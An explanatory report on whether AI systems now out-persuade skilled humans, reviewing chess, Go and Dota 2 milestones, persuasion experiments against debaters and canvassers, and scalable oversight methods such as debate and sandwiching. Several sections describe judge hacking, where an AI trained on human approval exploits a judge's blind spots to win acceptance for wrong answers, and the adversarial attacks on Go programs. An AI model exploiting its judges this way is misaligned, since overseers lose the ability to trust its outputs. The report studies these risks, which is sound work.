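# Superhuman AI in poetry, argument and politics: can human judges still evaluate AI persuasion?

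## What would it mean for an AI to be superhuman at language?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best human. Computers became superhuman at chess between 1997 and 2006 and at Go in 2016 and 2017, and in 2019 a system from OpenAI beat the world champions at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are superhuman at writing poems, arguing cases and drafting political messages. They compare the models' work with that of skilled people by asking readers and listeners which text they prefer, or which one changed their minds.

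Unlike a chess result, a verdict on a piece of writing comes from the person the writer is trying to move. Developers also rely on human verdicts to train and supervise AI systems. If those systems become much better than people at winning favourable verdicts, such verdicts may stop being good evidence that an answer is true or that a poem is good.

### How machines passed people at games

According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of its chess computer, the machine lost its first match against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 4–2 in February 1996. IBM's engineers improved how it evaluated positions and hired more grandmasters to advise them. In May 1997 Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, won the rematch 3.5–2.5. Nobody disputed the score, although people argued afterwards about whether the conditions had favoured the machine.

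A one-point win in six games is weak evidence of superiority, and leading grandmasters still drew three matches against computers in 2002 and 2003. But in 2006 a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in the last major match of its kind. The best engines now give their human opponents a head start. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of fast online games 14–2 to an engine that started each game without one of its knights.

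A slower and stricter test took place in November 2025. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a report by Leela Chess Zero, the open-source project behind the same engine, describes 31 games in which the engine started without a rook. Its human opponents ranged from good club players to an International Master. They played for prize money and had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move. The engine ran on home computers, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen opponents at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

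Dota 2 is a more complicated game than chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play it. Two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, each team sees only the part of the map near its own units, and OpenAI Five had to choose an action some 20,000 times per game. It learned by self-play, facing its own latest version in 80% of its training games and an older one in the other 20%. A learning algorithm made it more likely to repeat choices that led to reward. The reward combined winning with smaller signals, such as collecting resources, which the researchers chose using their own knowledge of the game. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

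On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). That rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that humans abandoned as wins, but the system still won 99% of the other games.

The more serious qualification is that OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. OpenAI spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes and got the new ones to roughly the level of the top 5% of players, well short of professional. Calling it "superhuman at Dota 2" therefore needs a qualification, and some people who follow the game refuse to use the word at all. Still, anyone can state that qualification exactly, and a match with all 117 heroes would settle the argument.

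### Why nobody had to understand the moves

In games like Dota 2 and chess, the rules determine the winner, and checking the result takes far less skill than producing it. People who played Dota 2 against OpenAI Five noticed odd habits. It moved heroes around the map more than human teams do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when humans usually turn cautious, and used powerful abilities that humans tend to save. A spectator in 2019 could have argued either way about whether these habits were mistakes, but didn't need to settle that question to see that OpenAI Five kept winning. Similarly, a child who can recognise checkmate can confirm that a chess engine beat a grandmaster without understanding any of the ideas in the game.

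Chess players turn such results into ratings with a system that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for the United States Chess Federation. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score against B (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the expected score is one half. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1, so the denominator is 1 + 0.1 and A should score 1/1.1, about 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts Kasparov at 2795 when he was defeated, Magnus Carlsen's peak at 2882 (the highest human rating ever), and the best engines above 3600. By the formula, an engine rated 3600 should score about 98% against a player rated 2882. This estimate is rough because Elo ratings compare players within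 one pool, and engines mostly play other engines.

The formula can also estimate a player's strength from results, without anyone's opinion of how they played. In Jerusalem the rookless engine scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. A 71% score corresponds to a rating advantage of about 155 points, which puts the engine at 2321, the figure that Leela Chess Zero reports.

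Self-play depends on the same fact. OpenAI could run 45,000 years of Dota 2 without a human watching because the result of every game was easy to determine and persuasion could not change it. Once engines had shown their strength by winning, people could use them to grade humans. The Jerusalem organisers ran the games through another engine, Stockfish, and found that no human had won with a move accuracy below 97%. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, offers the rule of thumb that AI wins wherever people can formalise the final goal in terms a computer can process, but nobody has formalised what makes a speech good.

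### Putting a judge in place of the rules

In this report, a *judge* is the person or model whose verdict decides which answer, argument or text counts as better. For example, a judge might choose between two poems or two closing speeches to a jury.

Elo's formula is a special case of a statistical model for paired comparisons, which statisticians apply to consumer products as well as chess players. The same arithmetic can rate every poet or chatbot in a pool if we replace "A beat B" with "the judge preferred A to B". The ratings will even predict future verdicts fairly well if the judges' tastes stay the same.

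These ratings predict judges' verdicts, though. Suppose one system answers medical questions correctly in dull prose and another answers them wrongly but confidently, and judges who know no medicine prefer the confident one ten times out of eleven. The formula would rate the inaccurate system 400 points higher. Detecting the problem would require the *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of what any judge says. A chess result is itself the ground truth about who won, but a verdict on language can differ from the ground truth, and the rating doesn't show when it does.

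*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether or not the content is true. A doctor who talks a patient into a vaccination and a swindler who talks the same patient out of their savings have both persuaded the patient. *Manipulation* is narrower: it is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. The line blurs in practice, since it can be hard to say whether a well-chosen photograph of a sick child counts as a reason. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a contest that counts only changed minds gives manipulation as much credit as reasoned argument.

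These contests matter more because of their bearing on *oversight*, which means humans checking what an AI system does and correcting it. A large part of that checking consists of reading what the system wrote and deciding whether it is right. A poor chess player can oversee a chess engine by looking at its wins and losses, but there is no such list for a system that writes legal advice or research summaries. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. The best-known proposal is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge.

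Chess is also a discouraging precedent for partnership between humans and AI. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who divides a technology's progress into four phases: subhuman, human, superhuman and "ultrahuman", where no human can improve the machine's result even by helping. For some years after 1997, a human and a computer together played better chess than the computer alone. Later, the human contributed nothing or made the play worse. This mattered little to chess players, but a person who can only make the result worse cannot oversee an AI. For language, it therefore matters whether a system is superhuman or ultrahuman, and on which tasks.

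### Superhuman at persuading whom, and of what?

"Superhuman" is easy to define in chess, where a single rating ranks all players, but persuasion has no such measure, even if we ignore whether the persuader's claims are true. A system might beat every professional at getting strangers to give five dollars to charity, yet have no success at getting them to leave their church. It might shift opinions people formed last week but not those they have held since childhood, or change their answers on a questionnaire without changing how they vote.

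The audience matters as much as the belief. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, so they want reasons and are already partly willing to change their minds. Convincing them still counts as persuasion, but it takes a different skill from attracting followers to a cult. Persuading one person after reading everything they have ever posted online is also a different task from writing a single leaflet for everybody. People may also respond differently when they know they are talking to a machine.

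"Better than the best human" is also hard to define, because the best persuader depends on the audience. The person best able to persuade a particular retired farmer to see a doctor may be his daughter, who would probably lose to a professional in front of other audiences. Researchers who test language models against expert persuaders therefore have to pick a belief, an audience, a format and a set of experts, and their results apply only to that combination. The Dota 2 test was similarly restricted, to 17 of the game's 117 heroes, but nobody can write a full list of the situations that persuasion covers.

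### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some sceptics go further and doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible. They argue that some skills have much more room for improvement than others. Any careful player can force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can be superhuman at it. In chess, nearly 1,900 Elo points separate a beginner, at about 1000, from Carlsen at his peak. To these sceptics, persuasion looks more like noughts and crosses. They argue that most famous politicians rose only once, in circumstances that happened to suit them, and that few repeated their success elsewhere. Salespeople, once they have a fairly modest level of skill, do well by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

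Suppose luck, mood and prior loyalties leave so little room for talent that the best persuader alive would beat an average one only 55 times in 100 when competing for an undecided listener. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 35 points, less than a fiftieth of the gap between a beginner and Carlsen in chess.

Unlike chess positions, people also adapt to attempts to influence them. They resist when they sense that someone is trying to persuade them, and societies learn to warn against and ridicule tricks that worked a year earlier. Evolution may also have brought human brains close to the limit of what persuasion allows. Humans have been persuading each other, and guarding against persuasion, for a very long time, and success at both plausibly helped them leave descendants. Mathematics has no comparable history. If this argument is right, we should expect AI to surpass humans at mathematics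 well before it surpasses them at political persuasion.

These arguments and the replies to them rest on reasoning rather than experiments, but the replies have some force. People do seem to differ a lot in how persuasive they are. Lyndon Johnson's biographers describe him as unusually gifted at persuasion, and most people have met someone who could sell them nearly anything. More importantly, human constraints have limited what human persuaders achieved. A politician gives everyone the same speech for lack of time, but a language model could talk privately with each voter for fifteen minutes, using arguments chosen for that voter. It could also test many versions on simulated listeners first and keep whichever worked.

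Even a small advantage in persuasion can add up over many conversations. If a campaign has the same 55-in-100 advantage in a million separate conversations with undecided people, it comes out 100,000 people ahead. This assumes that the other side has nothing as good, that the conversations do not just repeat what people already hear from one another, and that the effect lasts until people act on it. All three assumptions can fail, the first probably soonest, since rivals can use the same models.

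The sceptics have a better case about politics than about oversight. Starting a mass movement is hard and public, and opponents push back. Getting a rater to prefer a wrong answer to a right one is much easier. The rater has usually asked for help and is not on guard against persuasion, no one is campaigning against the system, and it may get thousands of attempts. Even if no machine ever matches the great demagogues, a modest ability to make wrong answers look right would be enough to make a supervisor's judgments unreliable.

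### A lesson from Go

Computers also seemed to overtake humans at Go, the East Asian board game of surrounding territory, as they had at chess. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, in 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. Free programs such as KataGo and Leela Zero soon became so strong that top professionals normally cannot beat them.

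Researchers trained a program solely to beat superhuman Go programs, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the strategy it found. The attacker lets the victim build a group of stones that closes into a ring, then loosely surrounds the ring. The victim doesn't defend the group until it is too late to save it. Humans can use the same strategy without a computer's help. The paper reports that one of its authors, a Go expert, used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In one of those wins, the expert gave the program a nine-stone head start, the sort of handicap a teacher gives a pupil.

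KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to the program's training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo. After the developer added positions from that attack too, the researchers trained another that beat the May 2024 version. According to the paper, humans can easily handle all of the winning ring shapes correctly.

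A system can beat every human in ordinary play and still lose to a pattern that an amateur would spot. Ordinary play does not always reveal such weaknesses, which should lower confidence in any test that only lets people try to beat the system, including OpenAI's four public days of Dota 2. Similarly, a language model that persuades better than experts on average may fail badly with some audience or topic that nobody has tried.

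A less comfortable interpretation is that human judges are in KataGo's position. The attacking program won because its training against KataGo rewarded whatever made KataGo err, not because it was better at Go in general. A human judge is also competent on average but has blind spots that nobody has identified, and an AI system trained on the judge's approval is rewarded for finding them. *Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors and biases instead of by being right. KataGo's developer could see from the score that the program had lost, but a judge who falls for a bad argument generally doesn't notice.

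### Three kinds of question

How much of this matters depends on what the judge is deciding, and the evidence on AI persuasion covers three quite different cases.

Some questions have a *checkable answer*, such as what article 5 of a treaty requires or whether a program passes its tests. A researcher can compare the judge's verdict with the correct answer, and so measure both how often the persuader wins and how often it wins while wrong. These questions come closest to chess, and a judge who checks the answer can avoid being fooled by even a very eloquent liar.

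Other questions have a definite *answer that is hard to check*. A judge may lack the time or training to find out whether a 200-page proof contains an error or whether a new drug lengthens lives. The judge then has to rely on arguments from the system under examination. Scalable oversight is meant for these cases. They are hard to study, because an experimenter must already know the answer to tell whether the judge got it right.

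For questions of *taste or value*, such as which of two elegies is better or whether a state should tax inheritance, nobody knows how to establish an answer apart from what people think. It makes little sense to say that a judge got such a question wrong, at least in the way a judge can be wrong about a treaty. We can still ask whether the judge would give the same verdict next week or after a second reading, and whether the text influenced the judge by means the judge would accept if they were spelled out.

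Real speeches mix facts, predictions and appeals to values, and listeners judge each speech as a whole. A mayor who argues for a charge on driving into the city centre will mention how many cars entered last year, which anyone can look up. She will also predict how the charge would affect shops, which economists could study for a decade, and appeal to what cleaner air is worth to the people who would pay.

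## Do AI systems already out-persuade skilled humans?

AI systems already out-persuade skilled humans in text conversations with strangers about public policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared several leading language models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the models changed people's opinions more than any group of humans did. Taken together, experiments published up to May 2025 had found language models and humans about equally persuasive.

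### From Project Debater to parity

In 2011, after IBM's computers had won at chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, IBM researcher Noam Slonim proposed debating as the next public challenge. The resulting system, Project Debater, faced Harish Natarajan, who held the record for victories in debating competitions, in San Francisco in February 2019. They debated the motion "we should subsidize preschools". In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) describe how the system searched a huge collection of text for relevant claims, sorted them into themes and built short speeches from them. They add that the format was very short and that no tournament used it. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems could not match professional debaters.

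When large language models arrived, researchers mostly tested them against ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates with either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Each person received a topic, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms, and a side to argue. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

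When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two humans. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4% (1.812/2.812), so GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64 of every 100 comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.9% higher, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −16.2% to +77.3%, so GPT-4 may have had no advantage.

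The paper originally concluded that the personal information itself had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information gave P = 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The participants were also unusual listeners, because they had to argue for the side they drew. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their personal information, they tended to move further towards that side instead of towards their opponent's.

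In an early comparison with experts, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 only as a writer of messages. They showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, written by either GPT-4 or professional political consultants. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points out of 100 when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one. But the lead came from messages associated with the political right, such as the argument that American elections are rigged, and the two were about equal on left-leaning messages. The result may therefore reflect the particular consultants who wrote the right-leaning messages as much as GPT-4's skill.

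*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with humans. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI's average score and the humans', divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers), with a small correction for sample size. The pooled g was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), a negligible advantage for AI.

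That average combines results from quite different studies. The researchers estimate that about 76% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Of the twelve comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single fixed message instead of a conversation. The pool also included an early version of Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked with people taking a quiz and influenced their answers more than human persuaders with money at stake did. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, format and subject together. Live conversation seemed to favour AI, but the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that twelve results may be too few for this kind of analysis.

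Experienced debaters are a harder test than crowd workers. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five raters for each debate. The model ranked 6th of the 21 debaters and won 51.2% of the time, which is equivalent to a negligible advantage of about 8 Elo points. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and was well behind the best models by the time these results appeared in May 2026.

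Roush and colleagues claim more for their own system, DeepDebater, a team of AI agents that builds cases for American policy debate from over 3 million pieces of evidence used in school and college tournaments. It won 17 of 20 simulated rounds, or 85%. However, it faced cases that humans had written in advance, not a live opponent, and another language model, Gemini, decided who had won. Two other models judged the same rounds and gave it win rates of 80% and 83%, though the second figure presumably involves some averaging, since 83% of 20 is not a whole number. Five human debate coaches also preferred its work, scoring it 4.32 out of 5 for quality against 3.65 for human work, but they rated only single arguments, three from each side. Nobody measured whether DeepDebater changed a human listener's mind, so the word "superpersuasive" in the title is premature.

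### An experiment with experts

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, were much larger and used newer models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten stances on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money or raising the state pension age. The score was the average of three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired the participant with a human or an AI persuader, without telling them which. The two took turns typing, usually for about 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the stance again.

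People's answers can drift between two questionnaires even when nobody argues with them, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. A persuader's effect is how far participants' final agreement exceeded the control group's, in percentage points (pp), after adjusting for their starting opinion, the issue and the number of conversations they had already had. For example, if the control group ends at 50 on average and a comparable group ends at 58 after talking to debaters, the debaters' effect is 8 pp.

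The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every experiment used all of them. The researchers told the models to persuade mainly by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They registered their plans for all four experiments before collecting data, which left less room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

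The researchers worked hard to find good human opponents. The weakest group was ordinary people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. For the next group, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament in which 1,154 Prolific users held 9,475 conversations over three weeks, and invited back roughly the top tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters also voted for the stances they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

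| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice; about 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

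The four best persuaders in each group except the random laypeople also won bonuses of £250 to £1,000, while the top tenth of the laypeople got £10 each. Tournament winners and debaters earned a further bonus of up to about £15 per conversation, in proportion to how persuasive they were compared with AI. The debaters averaged £8.50.

AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points, and its lead over each group was far too large to be due to chance. The elite debaters came closest, and the confidence interval for AI's lead over them was 3.1 to 6.1 points.

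World-class debaters with three weeks' notice beat people recruited through a survey website by only 3.6 percentage points, which is less than AI's lead over the debaters. Talent and training therefore seem to make a modest difference, at least in a 14-minute chat, as sceptics of superhuman persuasion argue. But AI's lead counts against their other claim, that the best humans are already close to the limit of persuasion.

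A few people could still be more persuasive than AI even if their group's average was lower, so the researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness in the first two experiments. AI averaged 13.9 pp in those experiments, slightly more than across all three, while the highest of the 318 human estimates was 9.9 pp. The method pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, because most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations and could have scored well by luck. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly higher than AI. Chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if every human had been exactly as persuasive as AI.

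AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp, and in 45 of 49 subgroups. Its lead was widest among people who initially disagreed with the stance. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. Some of that gap may arise because a person who already rates a stance at 90 out of 100 can't move up by more than 10 points.

### Coaching the debaters, then slowing down the AI

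People have become better at board games by studying the programs that beat them, and the same might happen with persuasion. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. For two four-hour sessions, they used a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and read the instructions it had been following. They could also reread their old conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the participant, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

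The debaters evidently learned something from the coaching, since their messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, the highest of any human group. But that was only about 1.0 pp better than their own earlier performance, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. AI still beat them by 4.1 pp, compared with 6.0 pp in the first experiment, measured the same way. (The table's 4.6 pp is smaller because it uses AI's average over all three experiments.) The coaching lasted only eight hours, and these debaters had already competed for about nine years, so a longer course might have done more.

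Slowing down the AI worked much better. In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The second experiment therefore included a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for 51 words.

Language models are bad at sticking to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target every day with the formula

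target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which brings the overall average back to 51. This matches the average length of the AI's messages to the debaters', though individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

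The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI at full speed beat its slowed version by 4.2 pp. Because participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, the AI's speed and the length of its responses, or something that came with them, must have caused this advantage.

The result can fairly be described as AI being about as persuasive as a well-coached champion, with a superhuman advantage only in typing speed. Deep Blue also beat Kasparov partly through speed, and nobody suggests that it should have calculated at his pace. AI's speed is a concern in practice because a campaign or a fraudster who uses it to persuade people has no reason to slow it down.

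The earlier debates with GPT-4 also fit this explanation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal information about them, it was not clearly more persuasive than they were. But GPT-4 was also a weaker model than those in the newer experiments, so this is only a hint.

### Does AI win by making more claims?

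Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI wins because its speed lets it fit more facts into a conversation. They measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, with an automated system that counted them. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Coaching reportedly increased the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made about 3 claims before coaching and between 4 and 5 afterwards.

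The participants' ratings of their conversation partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings most for the strength of its arguments and how much the participant had learned, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings for how well it understood the participant and how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by only 6 to 7 points. Participants also found the slowed AI more human. If the AI had been winning through warmth or charm, one would expect its ratings for understanding and enjoyment to have fallen most.

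Claim density also tracked persuasive effect closely across 13 human and AI conditions. A straight line relating each condition's average effect to the logarithm of its average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). On a logarithmic scale, each doubling brings the same gain, so going from 3 claims to 6 should help as much as going from 18 to 36. The fit was about as close for the human groups alone (R² = 0.89) and the AI variants alone (R² = 0.90), so the overall pattern doesn't just reflect a difference between humans and AIs.

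Groups who made more claims persuaded more, as the researchers' explanation predicts, but this correlation doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion. Each of the 13 points is an average over many conversations, and averages can correlate strongly even when the number of claims predicts very little about any single conversation. The conditions also differ in other ways. Debaters cite more facts than random laypeople, but they presumably also choose better arguments and answer objections better. The full-speed AI writes more words and replies faster. Any of these differences could produce a similar correlation. The slowed AI doesn't resolve this, because the researchers changed its length, speed and number of claims together.

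In an analysis of individual conversations that left out the slowed AI, humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than AI when both made the same number of claims (confidence interval −3.0 to +1.1). So the number of claims could explain AI's entire lead, but up to 3 pp of it could also come from something else.

With the slowed AI included, the estimate changes sign, and humans are 1.4 pp more persuasive at an equal number of claims (−0.1 to 3.0). This may be because the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters, despite making more than twice as many claims in messages of roughly similar length. Based on the fitted relationship, the AI should have won by one or two points if only the number of claims mattered. Either the debaters used each claim more effectively, or many of the AI's extra claims were weak. A cleaner test would keep the length and speed of messages the same and vary only the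 number of claims.

### Asking for money

In earlier research, the conversations that changed people's opinions were not reliably the ones that got them to act, and dense information was less effective at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment, rather than just agreement on a questionnaire. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. A control group had a conversation about something else. The canvassers knew this cause well, since AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to concentrate on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

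Compared with the control group, participants gave 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The claim that AI was "nearly 3x" as effective is based on these figures. That ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from about 0 to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 10.8 pence with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

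Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about what might have moved them to give, including emotional appeals and other techniques that nobody had told it to use. The AI may have been better in all these respects, or participants who liked the conversation may just as well have rated everything about it highly. This experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so we can't tell whether speed mattered as much for donations as it did for opinions.

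Canvassers normally work in person, where they can see whether someone is about to walk away. They can't use much of their skill in a text chat. But charities and campaigns also contact people by text, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose.

### What was left after five to ten months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

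These data don't establish that human persuasion wears off faster than AI persuasion. AI kept about 15% of its original effect. If the elite debaters had kept the same share of their 8.3 pp, about 1.2 pp would be left, which a survey could easily miss. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. They had not preregistered the follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the time participants received a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

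The small effect that remained is still useful evidence that participants weren't only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because that explanation is hard to reconcile with a difference that lasts for months. There was also no sign that the AI's effect shrank faster than the humans' did. It should have if the AI's long, rapid messages worked by giving people no time to think of objections, since psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

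A single conversation with a persuasive AI left people less than 2 points from where they would otherwise have been. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each one would merely restore the same temporary shift.

### Where the result stops

The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and many took part more than once. AI's lead held in their first sessions, so practice doesn't explain the lead. But people who would never sign up for such a study may react differently, and a voter who isn't being paid can stop reading early.

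The chat software also put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in text, which kept them from using AI but also from using prepared answers, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. These limits matter a lot if AI's advantage comes from its speed. Champion debaters train to speak, and people speak several times faster than the 34 or so words a minute the debaters typed here. In a spoken debate, the AI would lose much of its lead in volume because listeners can only follow speech so fast, but we don't know whether it would also lose its lead in persuasion. Earlier studies found that political messages persuade only slightly better on video than in text, which suggests that a human face may help less than people would expect.

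The debaters in these experiments were also talking to strangers, so they had none of the trust that a friend or a family doctor starts with. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested. So the experiments support calling AI superhuman at persuading British strangers in short text chats, compared with some very good human persuaders.

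The ten stances also concern questions of value, which have no correct answer, so the AI could not have led anyone away from one. It may have persuaded people by telling them true and relevant things they hadn't known. Out-persuading humans therefore doesn't show that the AI misled its listeners. To show that, a researcher would also have to know which of its claims were false and whether the listeners noticed.

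## Can listeners tell when a persuasive AI is wrong?

Listeners can only partly tell when a persuasive AI is wrong. In experiments where the researchers knew the right answers, people who talked to a persuasive AI accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. But they seem to have relied mainly on what they already knew, and they hardly noticed when the AI made things up.

### Testing a judge with known answers

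To test a judge, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, unlike the debaters' questions of value. Persuaders argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, and the researchers count how often the judge accepts the right answers and how often the wrong ones.

The persuaders on the two sides must be equally able. If the better speaker argues for the truth, a judge who merely follows the more skilled side will appear to have good judgement. Researchers can avoid this by using the same AI model on both sides and randomly choosing the questions on which it argues for the wrong answer. The truth may still be easier to defend because more evidence supports it, but judges have that advantage in real life too.

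Known answers also let researchers practice supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. In *sandwiching*, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra sketched in 2021, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. For example, people with no medical training might question a model about a set of case histories and write a diagnosis for each. Doctors are involved only at the end, when they mark the diagnoses. If the marks are poor, the researchers change how the non-experts work with the model and try again.

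*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind on two hard question-answering tasks. Participants answered the questions by chatting with an imperfect model, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". The result is encouraging, but nobody had told the model to persuade participants of a wrong answer. Participants would face a harder test with a model that had a side to defend.

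The results of such a test need some care, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show good judgement. A judge who accepts everything accepts every true claim. Psychologists therefore measure *discrimination*, meaning how well a judge separates true claims from false ones, with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(acceptance rate for true claims) − z(acceptance rate for false claims)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −0.5 for 31%. A judge who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, whether the judge accepts 10% of each or 90%.

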